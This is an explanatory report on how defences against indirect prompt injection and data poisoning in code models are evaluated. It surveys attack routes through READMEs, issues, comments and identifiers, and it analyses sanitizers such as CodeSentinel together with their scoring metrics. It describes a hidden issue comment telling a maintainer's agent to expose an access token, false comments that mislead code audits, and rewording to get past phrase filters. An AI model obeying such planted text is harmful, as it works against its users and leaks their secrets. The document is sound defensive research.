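# How defences against prompt injection in code-generating systems are evaluated

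## What is prompt injection in code, and how is a defence against it scored?

Prompt injection is an attack in which text placed in a language model's input makes the model do something other than what its user asked for. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the text in a web page, a document or a piece of code that somebody else's model later loads during ordinary work.

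Code models (language models that write, complete or review code) face the indirect form in particular, because much of what they read was written by people their users don't know. One defence is a sanitizer, a program that searches this outside material for suspicious parts and removes or neutralizes them before the model reads it. Several research groups have published sanitizers that score well. How much a user can conclude from those scores depends on what the researchers counted, which attacks they tried, and how the sanitizer affected harmless code.

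### How strangers' text reaches the model

A developer who asks for a code completion usually sends the model more than the request. *CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the most direct study of a sanitizer for code, lists the sources of this extra material: GitHub repositories, Stack Overflow, documentation, commit messages, issue discussions, and source files that an automatic search retrieves. This material is the untrusted code context.

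Coding agents, code models that can also use tools such as a file editor or a command line, take in even more. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes limits on what such agents may do, names five routes from a project folder into the agent's input. The agent reads the README file on demand, and any contributor to the repository can change that file. It automatically loads an instruction file called AGENTS.md. It also picks up "skill files", prompt templates stored with the project, and reads comments and built-in documentation in the source code. Finally, it receives the output of every command it runs, so a tampered test program can print text straight into the model's input.

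On GitHub, the writer and reader of a text are often strangers with opposed interests. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes agents that sort incoming issues, review proposed changes and run commands during automated builds. Anyone with an account can file an issue, and the maintainers' own agent then reads it, often with a token that lets it change the repository. Human reviewers can miss an attack because GitHub does not display some of the text that an agent receives, such as HTML comments. One issue from July 2026 looked to maintainers like an ordinary bug report about a command-line tool, but its raw text contained a hidden comment telling the project's agent to expose an access token. Such attacks are rare, though more than half of those that Nakibly and Babo found in issues and pull requests targeted a maintainer's own agent.

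### Why the model cannot simply ignore it

SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and programmers have largely solved it. An attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by guaranteeing that the database treats the field as data, whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models allow no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can wrap outside text in delimiters, label it or add a warning, but as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out, these measures create no hard security boundary.

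An ordinary model converts a given token into the same list of numbers whether it appears in the user's request or in a retrieved file, so those numbers don't distinguish instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the representations of data tokens to give the model a signal from which it can learn the difference.

Measurements confirm the problem. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) planted small tasks in material that models were only meant to process, and scored how often the models did not carry them out. Scores ranged from 13.3% to 73.2%, so even the best model carried out more than a quarter of the planted tasks. That model, Gemma-2B, belonged to a family that did poorly at its ordinary tasks, an early sign that resistance and usefulness need to be measured separately. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) planted instructions in passages for question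 answering. GPT-5 completed the attacker's task in 70% of cases, Gemini-3-Pro in 83% and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 in 31%. Newer models have since replaced these, and answering questions differs from writing code, so the figures are weak evidence about current coding agents. They do show that models remained vulnerable after deliberate efforts to train them to resist.

### A definition for code

Cheng and colleagues give the attack a precise form. Let P be the developer's trusted prompt, C the outside code context, X the two combined into one input, and f the victim model, which is the model the attacker wants to steer. The attacker places a trigger S in C such that two conditions hold:

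- f(X) = the malicious output
- f(X with S neutralized) = the safe output

Neutralizing a trigger means deleting it or replacing it with something harmless while keeping the code syntactically valid. The second condition is the important one because it requires the trigger to cause the bad output, not just be something ugly near it.

The definition doesn't require the trigger to be an instruction. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a model audits a C program for a memory fault. A misleading identifier leads the model to the unsafe answer, and a neutral name restores the correct one. Injection therefore includes false evidence as well as disguised commands, and a defence that detects only commands will miss the false evidence. Geng and colleagues found the same problem outside code. When their attack consisted of false information bearing on the user's question, it succeeded in 81% of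 cases without a defence and still succeeded in 67% with a sanitizer called PISanitizer.

### Where a trigger can hide in a program

A sanitizer for code can use the grammar of the programming language to divide a file into parts. Here is a harmless Python function:

```python
def greet(name):
    message = "Hello, " + name
    # Callers add the punctuation.
    return message
```

A parser turns it into a syntax tree, in which each element of the code is a node:

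```text
module
└─ function_definition
   ├─ identifier                     greet
   ├─ parameters
   │  └─ identifier                  name
   └─ block
      ├─ expression_statement
      │  └─ assignment
      │     ├─ identifier            message
      │     └─ binary_operator
      │        ├─ string             "Hello, "
      │        └─ identifier         name
      ├─ comment                     # Callers add the punctuation.
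      └─ return_statement
         └─ identifier               message
```

The node names come from Tree-sitter, the parsing library that CodeSentinel uses. According to Tree-sitter's *Basic Parsing*, the library builds a concrete syntax tree, with a node for every token, including commas and parentheses. The drawing above leaves out punctuation, keywords and the inner parts of the string. Every node also records where it starts and ends in the source text, so a sanitizer can remove one comment without changing the line below it.

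Comments have no effect when a program runs. The *Lexical analysis* chapter of Python's reference manual states that they are "ignored by the syntax". A language model does not ignore them, because its training rewards it for using documentation to work out what code is for. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) tests the effect of this difference by placing instructions only in comments and other regions that a compiler skips, then asking models to analyse the file. Comments can also mislead a model without giving it instructions. *CodeCrash* (2025) inserts plausible but false comments, such as ones suggesting that a variable is useless, to see whether they disrupt a model's reasoning about the program.

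Identifiers are the names a programmer chooses, here `greet`, `name` and `message`. Renaming `message` consistently doesn't change what the function returns, but the name gives human and machine readers a strong hint about its purpose. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) isolates the effect of names by presenting the same program with informative names, with blank placeholders, and with names borrowed from an unrelated program, so any change in a model's answers must come from the names. However, if a sanitizer renames the parameter `name`, a call elsewhere such as `greet(name="Ada")` will break.

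The string node affects execution, because "Hello, " ends up in the result. In many programs, though, a string is only used in a log entry or an error message, so an attacker can insert text there that the model reads but that changes little at run time.

A block is a group of statements. The block in `greet` always runs, but a file can also contain blocks that never run, such as the body of a condition that is always false. Cheng and colleagues call a statement or block a decoy when it scores low on reachability from the program's entry points and high on salience to the model. A decoy is meant to draw a code reviewer's attention away from the real defect.

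Sanitizing is feasible because comments and names have what Cheng and colleagues call "weak or no" run-time effects, so a program often still works after a sanitizer removes a comment or changes a name. But comments and names also help the model when there is no attack, and a sanitizer that strips them freely will remove information the model needed.

### Four kinds of defence

A **detector** only flags material. In Geng and colleagues' set-up, a flagged input produces a fixed rejection message instead of an answer. This can lose a lot of useful content. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) gives the example of a 50-page financial report that a detector discards because of one planted sentence.

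A **sanitizer** flags an injection and then edits the input so that the model can still do its task with what remains. This is harder than detection because the sanitizer must locate the injected text, not just establish that it exists. *PISanitizer* (2025) discusses an intermediate design, attribution, which searches for the injected text only after a detector flags the input, so it misses any injection the detector misses.

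Developers can also **train the model to resist** attacks. The user then needs no extra program, but training requires access to the model's weights, which customers of a closed commercial model don't have. Results on code are not encouraging. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach* reports that attacks on the code task of the BIPIA benchmark succeeded 82.0% of the time against SecAlign, a method of this kind, and 83.0% of the time with no defence. The paper advocates a rival method, so its comparison may be biased. Geng and colleagues tested a later version, SecAlign++, on a code-completion dataset called LCC. A standard attack succeeded in only 11% of cases, but the score on clean inputs fell from 0.61 to 0.22.

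Finally, a developer can **limit what an agent may do**, regardless of what it has read. David C recommends this approach, with safeguards that do not depend on a language model, and warns against filters for known bad phrases because attackers can reword a phrase endlessly. According to *SecInfer* (2025), a loose policy leaves openings for attack, while an overly strict one raises so many false alarms that users may abandon the system. Limits on tools also do not stop an attack that makes a model suggest insecure code which the developer then accepts, because the model has used no forbidden tool.

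Published tables do not always classify these defences the same way. *PromptArmor* (2025) classifies programs that find and filter injected content as detection, while Geng and colleagues classify sanitizers, including PromptArmor, as prevention. A reader comparing two papers therefore has to check what each defence does after it flags something. From here on, this report focuses on sanitizers and uses the other three kinds of defence as comparisons.

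### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a test set contains 200 syntax nodes, of which an attacker planted 20. A sanitizer flags 24 nodes, and 16 of those are malicious. Every node falls under one of four outcomes:

| | Malicious node | Benign node |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 true positives (TP) | 8 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 4 false negatives (FN) | 172 true negatives (TN) |

The usual scores follow from these counts.

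- **Precision**, the share of flagged nodes that are malicious, is TP / (TP + FP) = 16/24, or about 0.67.
- **Recall**, the share of malicious nodes that the sanitizer flags, is TP / (TP + FN) = 16/20 = 0.80.
- **F1**, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 32/44, or about 0.73.
- **False positive rate**, the share of benign nodes that the sanitizer flags, is FP / (FP + TN) = 8/180, or about 4.4%.

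A false positive rate of only 4.4% still makes a third of the flags in this example wrong, because benign nodes outnumber malicious ones nine to one. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) argues that detectors need an extremely low false positive rate to be useful and that many existing ones fall short. F1 does not show which kind of error a sanitizer makes, though the difference matters greatly for security. A sanitizer with an F1 of 0.80 could have precision and recall both at 0.80, or it could never flag wrongly but miss a third of the triggers, or it could catch every trigger but be wrong in a third of its flags.

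### From detection to protection

Unlike those scores, **attack success rate** requires running the victim model. It is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's intended outcome occurs. Testers measure it with and without the defence, and the difference is the protection gained.

The method used to decide whether the outcome occurred affects the score. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach* criticises evaluations that only match a pattern in the response, because the attacker's output can appear anywhere in it and a narrow match will undercount successes. Geng and colleagues had a second language model judge each response, then checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and found 98 correct. The judge still reported a few successful attacks when no attack was present, because some legitimate tasks overlapped with the attacker's.

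**Benign utility** is how well the system does its ordinary job when nobody is attacking. For code the natural measure is pass@1, the share of programming problems for which a single generated solution passes the tests; for completion, testers may compare the output with the code the original programmer wrote. Attack success rate means little without this second number. On the LCC code-completion data, with a small open model, Geng and colleagues found that a detector called Attention-Tracker held attack success at zero, while the score on clean inputs dropped from 0.61 to 0.17. PISanitizer let 2% of the same standard attacks through and kept the clean score at 0.62. A table of attack success rates alone would rank Attention-Tracker first. (PISanitizer comes from Geng's own group, and an attack that adapted to it succeeded 70% of the time.)

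An evaluation of a sanitizer therefore has to show that it finds the malicious parts, that it stops the attack, and that it does not harm ordinary work. Precision and recall measure the first, but the second does not follow from it. If a file holds three copies of a trigger and any one of them is enough for the attack, a sanitizer that removes two has a recall of 0.67 but prevents nothing. If the attack instead needs three pieces together, removing one stops it, even though recall is only 0.33. The effect on ordinary work also has to be tested, because a sanitizer that deleted all the outside context would have perfect recall and stop every attack hidden there, but would also remove the code the model needs.

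## How do the tested defences decide what is suspicious?

A sanitizer has to rely on measurable signs that tend to accompany an attack, because it cannot observe the attacker's intentions. The choice of signs determines which attacks it can find. Cheng and colleagues compared four defences that use different signs. Their own, CodeSentinel, looks for known attack patterns and improbable text, and measures how much each part of the code influences a model's answer. DePA looks for lines that make the rest of a program harder to predict, and KillBadCode looks for tokens that have this effect across a whole dataset. CodeGarrison is a neural network trained on labelled examples of clean and manipulated code.

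CodeSentinel also differs from the others in purpose. It cleans code that a trained model is about to read. DePA, KillBadCode and CodeGarrison come from research on data poisoning, an attack in which someone plants manipulated samples in a model's training data. They were meant mainly for cleaning training sets, so a comparison on prompt injection tests them outside their original purpose.

### How CodeSentinel chooses what to examine

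CodeSentinel parses the outside code with Tree-sitter and collects all comments, strings and identifiers as candidate nodes, along with possible decoys, which are statements or blocks with low reachability and high salience. It scores both properties from 0 to 1 and compares each score with a threshold. It bases the reachability score on function calls, control flow and data flow, and the salience score on lexical cues and "local scoring proxies" that Cheng and colleagues do not specify further.

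Cheng and colleagues first describe an ideal search, which would consider every set S of up to m candidates and choose the set that maximizes this quantity:

```text
change in the model's output when S is neutralized  −  λ × damage to the code
```

Damage here means such things as parse errors and unsafe renaming, and λ sets how much they count. The number of sets grows quickly. With 40 candidates and a limit of three nodes, there are already 10,700 sets to try. CodeSentinel instead scores nodes one at a time, in three layers:

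```text
flag node n if  s1(n) > τ1
otherwise flag it if  s2(n) > τ2
otherwise flag it if  s3(n) > τ3
```

CodeSentinel's three layers produce the scores s1, s2 and s3, and Cheng and colleagues chose the thresholds τ using validation data. The layers run in order from least to most computation, and a node that one layer flags skips the rest. Skipping layers saves time but has little effect on the result, because a flagged node ends up in the same final set whichever layer flags it. It affects the result only when layer 3, which accepts a limited number of nodes, would otherwise reach its limit. CodeSentinel edits the code only after it has finished scoring, so removing one node cannot change the score of another.

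### Layer 1: known patterns, odd characters and disconnected code

Layer 1 takes the highest of three risk scores:

```text
s1(n) = max( R_regex, R_lex, R_graph )
```

R_regex responds to phrases typical of injections, such as attempts to override earlier instructions or to give the model a new role. An attacker can get around it by rewording the injection, a weakness that David C pointed out in phrase filters generally. R_lex responds to invisible characters, dense punctuation, repeated control tokens and very long unbroken strings.

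R_graph equals salience × (1 − reachability) and does not depend on wording. A block with a salience of 0.9 and a reachability of 0.1 scores 0.81, while an equally salient block with a reachability of 0.9 scores 0.09. This part targets Flashboom, an attack that uses decoys.

The smoothing in layer 1 of CodeSentinel seems to work against its stated purpose, which is to avoid false alarms on short names. It replaces the share of odd characters in a node, c/L, with (c + ε)/(L + ε), where c is the number of odd characters and L is the length of the text. Adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction below 1 makes the fraction larger, which makes false alarms more likely. For a three-character name with one odd character and ε = 1, the ratio rises from 0.33 to 0.50. If ε is tiny, the smoothing has almost no effect.

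### Layer 2: text the model did not expect

Some attackers use an optimization program to generate text that steers a model, and this text often looks like gibberish. Language models assign such text a low probability, so a defence can use those probabilities to detect the attack. The attacked model may not make its probabilities available, especially if it is a commercial service, so CodeSentinel calculates probabilities with a local model instead, called a surrogate.

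For each token in a node, the surrogate gives a loss:

```text
r_i = −log( probability of token i, given everything before it )
```

A token with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a token with a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9. Averaging these losses over a file would hide a short injection. If a 2,000-token file has an average loss of 1.5 and an attacker replaces eight tokens with ones whose loss is 8, the average rises only to 1.53.

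CodeSentinel avoids this by working within one node and averaging only its highest losses, a technique called Min-K% because it uses the K% of tokens with the lowest probability. The fraction k adapts to the node:

```text
k = k_base(node type) × H / log N,   kept between k_min and k_max
```

N is the number of tokens in the node, and H is the entropy of their losses, which is high when the losses are spread evenly and low when a few tokens account for most of the total. When the losses are spread evenly, H / log N is close to 1 and k stays near its base value. When one token accounts for most of the total loss, k shrinks until the average covers little besides that token, so harmless neighbouring tokens cannot dilute its loss.

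The average of the highest losses is called MeanTopK. CodeSentinel also calculates MaxWinLoss, the highest average over a short run of consecutive tokens, and MaxSpike, the largest jump in loss between neighbouring tokens. Since an ordinary string may be less predictable than an ordinary identifier, it compares each signal with clean nodes of the same type:

```text
Z = (signal − mean for clean nodes of this type) / (their standard deviation + ε)

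s2(n) = max( Z_MeanTopK,  α × Z_MaxWinLoss + (1 − α) × Z_MaxSpike )
```

This calibration works better when the clean nodes closely resemble the code under test. For example, a project with Japanese comments could look anomalous if the calibration comments are in English, and layer 1 might also react to the non-English characters.

### Layer 3: how much a node changes the answer

Layer 2 has little to detect in a false comment written in fluent English, so layer 3 temporarily neutralizes a node and checks whether the surrogate's answer changes. This check is close to the definition of the attack, which requires a trigger to cause the malicious output.

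Checking every node this way would take a lot of computation, so CodeSentinel first selects the nodes that are sensitive to context. For each token in a node, it compares the surrogate model's loss given the full input with its loss given only the node's text. It then averages the largest differences in each node and checks the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold, up to a fixed number per sample.

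CodeSentinel neutralizes each kind of node differently. It deletes a comment or replaces it with a neutral one, replaces a string with a harmless one of a compatible type, renames an identifier consistently within its scope, and turns an unreachable decoy into code that does nothing. It then reads the surrogate's output probabilities at one position. For code completion, this is the next token at the cursor, and for an audit it is the start of the answer, where the options are labels such as "vulnerable" and "safe".

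Let P be the probabilities with the node in place and Q the probabilities after neutralization. The score is their Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of them with their average M:

```text
M = (P + Q) / 2
s3(n) = JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)
```

With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and about 0.69 when they have no outcome in common.

### One comment through layers 2 and 3

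This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a model is auditing a C program for a memory fault, and an attacker has added a plausible but false comment that makes the program seem safe. The comment has eight tokens, and the surrogate gives them losses of 2.0, 1.0, 3.0, 0.5, 1.5, 4.0, 1.0 and 3.0. k_base for comments is 0.30, and MaxWinLoss uses runs of four tokens.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
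|---|---|---|
| Evenness of the losses, H / log N | 1.91 / 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Fraction k | 0.30 × 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Tokens to average | 0.28 × 8 = 2.2, rounded up | 3 |
| MeanTopK | (4.0 + 3.0 + 3.0) / 3 | 3.33 |
| MaxWinLoss | (1.5 + 4.0 + 1.0 + 3.0) / 4 | 2.375 |
| MaxSpike | 4.0 − 1.0 | 3.0 |

Clean comments average 3.0, 2.2 and 2.6 on these three signals, with standard deviations of 0.8, 0.5 and 1.0, so the Z values are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.40. With α = 0.5, s2 is the larger of 0.42 and 0.375. This is far below a threshold of 2, so layer 2 passes the comment as normal.

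Suppose the comment is sensitive enough to context to enter layer 3. With it in place, the surrogate gives "safe" a probability of 0.80 and "vulnerable" 0.20. Without it, the probabilities reverse. M is then 0.50 for each label, and both halves of the formula give the same value:

```text
s3 = 0.80 × log(0.80/0.50) + 0.20 × log(0.20/0.50) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193
```

With a threshold of 0.10, layer 3 flags the comment.

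Suppose the comment had instead been a genuine warning that a pointer may be empty. The surrogate would favour "vulnerable" at 0.80 with the comment and "safe" at 0.80 without it. The score would again be 0.193, and CodeSentinel would remove a warning that the auditor needed. Layer 3 measures how much influence a node has but cannot distinguish good influence from bad, so its accuracy depends on malicious nodes usually being more influential than useful ones. It also checks only the next token, so it could miss a trigger that leaves that token unchanged but alters the code several lines later.

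### How CodeSentinel edits what it flags

In its default mode, prompt-only sanitization, CodeSentinel edits only the copy it sends to the model and leaves the repository unchanged. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that this copy always behaves like the original, because strings and identifiers can affect how a program runs. An agent working from a copy with changed names might also write edits that don't fit the real file.

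CodeSentinel has a stricter compile-preserving mode for languages with suitable rewriting tools. This mode renames identifiers consistently within their scope, uses only type-compatible strings, and removes a decoy only when its analysis proves that the program cannot reach it. CodeSentinel then parses the result again and rejects any edit that breaks the syntax. This check is weaker than compiling the program, since code can parse correctly and still refer to a name that no longer exists.

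### What each layer contributes, and whether the surrogate matters

Cheng and colleagues tested the layers with an ablation, which compares versions of a system with some parts missing. On a subset of their data, they started with layer 1 and then added the other two. F1 and recall rose while precision remained stable. The higher recall was expected, since with fixed thresholds an extra layer can only add flags. The stable precision is more informative because it means the added flags were correct about as often as the earlier ones.

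Layer 3 performed best when each layer ran alone, and it was also the slowest. Cheng and colleagues present these results as evidence that all three layers are necessary, but testing that claim requires a version that keeps layer 3 and drops one of the others, which they do not report. A faster layer might mainly save time by catching nodes that layer 3 would have caught anyway.

Cheng and colleagues also changed the surrogate, using two versions of Salesforce's CodeGen with 350 million parameters, the larger Qwen3.5-4B, and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. They describe F1 as stable, and detection as stable when the attack and the surrogate used different tokenizers (programs that divide text into tokens). A user may therefore not need a large local model. They do not state whether they reset the thresholds for each surrogate, which would make stable scores easier to achieve. Stable detection also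 does not show that the victim responds to the same nodes as the surrogate.

### DePA: lines that make a program harder to predict

*Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (Tsai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced DePA to find dead code in training data. An attacker can poison the data by inserting statements that never run or have no useful effect, which the model learns to associate with an output the attacker wants. Four of the CodeSentinel paper's five authors also worked on DePA, so the comparison is partly between a group's new method and its own earlier one.

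DePA takes a programming task, which consists of a written description and a piece of code, and measures how predictable they are to a language model. It uses perplexity, the exponential of the average token loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

DePA deletes one line at a time and uses CodeLlama, a code model with 7 billion parameters, to calculate the perplexity of what remains. For a program of n lines, the score of line i is the average over all the versions that still contain it:

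```text
score(i) = 1/(n − 1) × Σ PPL(description + code without line j),   for every j except i
```

This average leaves out only the version without line i, so a line scores high when deleting it makes the rest of the program easier to predict. Suppose a program has four lines, and deleting each in turn gives perplexities of 5.0, 5.2, 3.0 and 4.8 (again invented numbers). The third line scores (5.0 + 5.2 + 4.8)/3 = 5.0, while the others score between 4.27 and 4.40.

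DePA flags a line when its score exceeds the program's mean by more than 1.5 standard deviations. Here the mean is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 0.29, so DePA flags the suspicious line, which is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. A task counts as poisoned if DePA flags at least one of its lines.

DePA compares each line only with the rest of its own program, so it may flag the most unusual line in a clean program. If line scores were normally distributed, about 7% of clean lines would exceed the threshold, and about four in ten clean eight-line programs would contain at least one such line. In a program of three lines or fewer, no line's score can be far enough from the mean for DePA to flag it.

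Tsai and colleagues tested whole-task detection on MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short Python problems, after poisoning 5% of the tasks. DePA's average F1 was 0.28. They compared it with ONION, an earlier detector for natural-language text that removes single words and checks whether perplexity falls. The best of four versions of ONION scored 0.14. The others scored 0.09, about what a detector would get by flagging every task. Raising DePA's threshold to 1.9 standard deviations increased its average F1 to 0.45, as one would expect if false alarms were the main problem.

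DePA did much better at locating the inserted lines, with an average accuracy of 0.85 across four Python datasets. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was 0.80. This measure does not depend on the threshold. When Tsai and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to create dead code to evade DePA on MBPP, DePA's F1 was 0.19 and its locating accuracy was 0.70. They also warn of false positives when an attacker changes variable or function names instead of adding lines.

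### KillBadCode: tokens that make a dataset less natural

Human-written code is repetitive, and even simple statistical methods can predict much of it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this regularity to look for planted tokens in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*. Their method, KillBadCode, takes a whole dataset that may contain poisoned samples and some clean code in the same language. In their tests, its performance stopped improving at about 2,000 clean snippets.

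KillBadCode first trains a 4-gram model on the clean code. Such a model predicts each token from the three before it. For every snippet in the suspect dataset, KillBadCode then deletes one token at a time and calculates whether the average loss falls. A fall means that the snippet looks more natural without the token. Finally, it adds up the falls for each distinct token t over the whole dataset:

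```text
score(t) = Σ max( 0, loss with t − loss without t ),   over every occurrence of t
```

KillBadCode treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as suspected triggers and deletes every sample that contains any of them. It deletes the whole sample because a poisoned sample usually also has a false label, which would remain if only the trigger were removed.

The defence must add up each token's suspicion scores across the whole dataset, because a single snippet can be misleading. In one snippet that Sun and colleagues examined, the harmless token `hex` scored higher than the planted token `rb`, but `rb` had the higher total across all the snippets.

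The method performed worse with a more capable language model. On Devign, a dataset of C code for finding defects, the 4-gram and CodeLlama versions both caught every poisoned sample, but the 4-gram version wrongly flagged 3.81% of clean samples and the CodeLlama version 92.87%. Sun and colleagues explain that a large model can use distant context to interpret an odd token, so the token has little effect on its predictions. The effect is stronger in the 4-gram model because it uses only a few neighbouring tokens.

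Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode on 20 combinations of poisoning strategy and task, using C, Java and Python datasets with 1% of the training samples poisoned. Per-sample recall was 100% in every combination. Their abstract gives an average false positive rate of 8.30%, though the 20 results average about 6.8%. The reported precision is harder to accept. For one attack on Devign it is 96.42%, but at a poisoning rate of 1%, perfect recall and a false positive rate of 3.81% would give a precision of about 21%. The reported figure fits a test with about as many poisoned samples as clean ones.

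Deleting the flagged samples removed most of the effect of the poisoning. On the defect-detection task, the attack succeeded 99.24% of the time against a model trained on the poisoned data and 33.53% of the time against one trained on the cleaned data. A model trained on unpoisoned data gave the attacker's answer in 30.82% of cases through ordinary mistakes. But the defence's performance depended heavily on the tokenizer. When Sun and colleagues replaced CodeLlama's tokenizer with that of CodeBERT, an older code model, average recall on this task fell from 100% to 8.37%.

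### CodeGarrison: a classifier trained on examples

Ghannoum and Ghafari (2025), in *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models*, trained CodeGarrison on labelled examples to recognize manipulated Java code, rather than using a formula for what counts as unnatural. For each code sample, it gives a probability that the sample is clean or poisoned, but it doesn't indicate which part is responsible.

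CodeGarrison first converts each sample into three embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its features. Code2Vec builds one from paths through the syntax tree, CodeBERT builds one that reflects the meaning of tokens in context, and FastText builds one from fragments of words. A neural network with convolutional and recurrent layers then combines the three and classifies the sample.

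The main dataset contained 250,000 Java samples, half of them clean. Ghannoum and Ghafari created the poisoned half with DAMP, MHM, ALERT and their own CodeFooler, four techniques that rename identifiers or add unused code. They used 80% of the dataset for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing. On the test samples, CodeGarrison had a precision of 0.941, a recall of 0.933 and an F1 of 0.937. This F1 is not comparable with DePA's 0.28 at a poisoning rate of 5%, because CodeGarrison was scored on whole samples from a dataset that was half poisoned.

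CodeBERT's embedding contributed the most. Alone, it reached 92.5% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for Code2Vec and 79.2% for FastText. Combining the three raised accuracy to 95.0%.

Ghannoum and Ghafari also left out one technique at a time during training and then tested CodeGarrison on it. Accuracy was 92.5% for DAMP, 95.1% for MHM and 93.8% for ALERT, but only 60.9% for CodeFooler, where guessing would give 50%. They attribute the low score to CodeFooler hardly changing the embeddings, which leaves the classifier with little to detect. (One passage of the paper gives 68.6% for CodeFooler, but only 60.9% fits the reported average of 85.6%.) The comparison with ONION is less clear because the paper's results table gives ONION's accuracy as 89% to 91%, a few points behind CodeGarrison, while the text gives 42% to 54%.

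### How fair is the comparison?

| Defence | Takes in | Gives out | Sign of an attack | Developers' purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeSentinel | The user's prompt and outside code | A cleaned copy of the code | A known pattern, improbable text, or a large influence on the answer | Clean code before a model reads it |
| DePA | One task description and its code | A verdict on the task, with suspicious lines | A line whose removal makes the program easier to predict | Clean training data |
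| KillBadCode | A whole dataset and some clean code | Ten suspected tokens and a reduced dataset | A token whose removal makes code more natural across the dataset | Clean training data |
| CodeGarrison | One Java sample | A verdict on the sample | Similarity to known poisoned samples | Clean training data, or flag code in an editor |

Cheng and colleagues report an average node-level F1 of 0.80 for CodeSentinel, 0.70 for CodeGarrison, 0.51 for DePA and 0.30 for KillBadCode. The three older defences don't classify individual nodes, so their scores depend on how their outputs were converted to node-level verdicts. A larger problem is that these defences are being used for a different purpose from their original one, which affects KillBadCode the most.

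KillBadCode needs a trigger to recur across many samples because it adds up evidence over a dataset. A developer who retrieves one file has no such dataset, and the `hex` example shows how misleading a single snippet can be. Sun and colleagues also state that KillBadCode is unsuitable for triggers in comments, one of the main places where a prompt injection can be hidden.

The defence's assumption that triggers look unnatural is also less reliable outside training data. Sun and colleagues found that a common token such as `get`, which appears in 61.48% of the snippets in one Python dataset, makes a poor trigger. It occurs with so many different outputs during training that the model cannot learn a strong link between it and the attacker's target. An attacker who injects text into a prompt doesn't need the model to learn a new link. The model can already process ordinary words, so a natural-looking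 name or comment can mislead it immediately.

DePA can examine one program at a time, but it searches for added lines. Several of the attacks in the comparison change only names, and DePA's developers expected it to have difficulty with such changes. CodeGarrison is the closest to the new task. Ghannoum and Ghafari trained it on renamed identifiers and unused code that alter a model's predictions, and they proposed using it to check code in an editor as well as to clean datasets. This similarity may explain why it came closest to CodeSentinel in the comparison, but nobody has tested this.

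Cheng and colleagues set CodeSentinel's thresholds on validation samples from the same six attack families as the test. They do not report whether they also reset DePA's threshold or retrained CodeGarrison on these families. Such tuning can make a large difference. In DePA's own results, raising the threshold from 1.5 to 1.9 standard deviations increased its F1 from 0.28 to 0.45.

Cheng and colleagues' survey of defences marks none of the three older methods as designed for indirect prompt injection. It lists several others that are, including SecAlign and an instruction detector, but the main comparison leaves them out. They say they set such methods apart because most target natural-language prompts. That is a fair description, but comments and strings often contain natural language, and a general sanitizer such as PISanitizer or PromptArmor could have processed the same files. The results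 support the claim that CodeSentinel detects these injections better than the three repurposed poisoning detectors, but it has not been tested against a sanitizer built for prompt injection.

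## What should count as one detection: a file, a line, a node or a token?

Cheng and colleagues report a node-level F1 for every defence they compare, although CodeGarrison judges whole samples and DePA judges lines. The same set of flags can score very high or very low depending on which unit the tester counts.

### What each unit is good for

A verdict on a whole file is enough if the response also applies to the whole file, as when an agent refuses to load it, a maintainer reviews it by hand, or a researcher deletes it from a training set. A sanitizer needs a more precise verdict because it has to select which parts of the file to edit.

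Whole-input verdicts can also become unreliable when the input is long. Three detectors did badly in *PISanitizer*'s tests on six long-context datasets, including the LCC code-completion data. DataSentinel and AttentionTracker flagged every clean input. Prompt-Guard flagged no clean inputs but missed 50% to 99% of the injected ones, depending on the dataset.

Lines suit human reviewers because version-control tools usually show changes line by line. But a line isn't always a natural unit of code. Tsai and colleagues point out that C++ allows several statements on one line, while Python programmers sometimes split a long statement across several lines to follow style rules.

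A parser identifies where each syntax node begins and ends, so a sanitizer can replace a comment or a string and leave valid code behind. But nodes can contain other nodes, which makes detections harder to count. A decoy block may hold names, strings and comments that are also candidates for removal. If a tester labels the block as one malicious node and a detector flags five names inside it, the tester has to decide whether to count that as one hit or five false alarms.

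Tokens are the smallest of these units and exist in any text, not just in code. But removing tokens can cut a string or a name in half, and the code may then fail to parse. Models also split the same text into tokens differently, so a token-level score depends partly on the tokenizer. Testers can record the character positions where each trigger starts and ends, then convert them to whatever unit they need. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) used this method to create token labels for five models.

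### One set of flags, four scores

In a hypothetical set of 100 files, 50 are poisoned with two triggers each. A detector flags one trigger and three benign nodes in every poisoned file, and nothing in the clean files.

At file level, the detector flags all 50 poisoned files and no others, so its precision and recall are both 1. At node level, it flags 200 nodes, of which 50 are correct, and misses the other 50 triggers. Its precision is 50/200 = 0.25, its recall is 50/100 = 0.50, and its F1 is 0.33.

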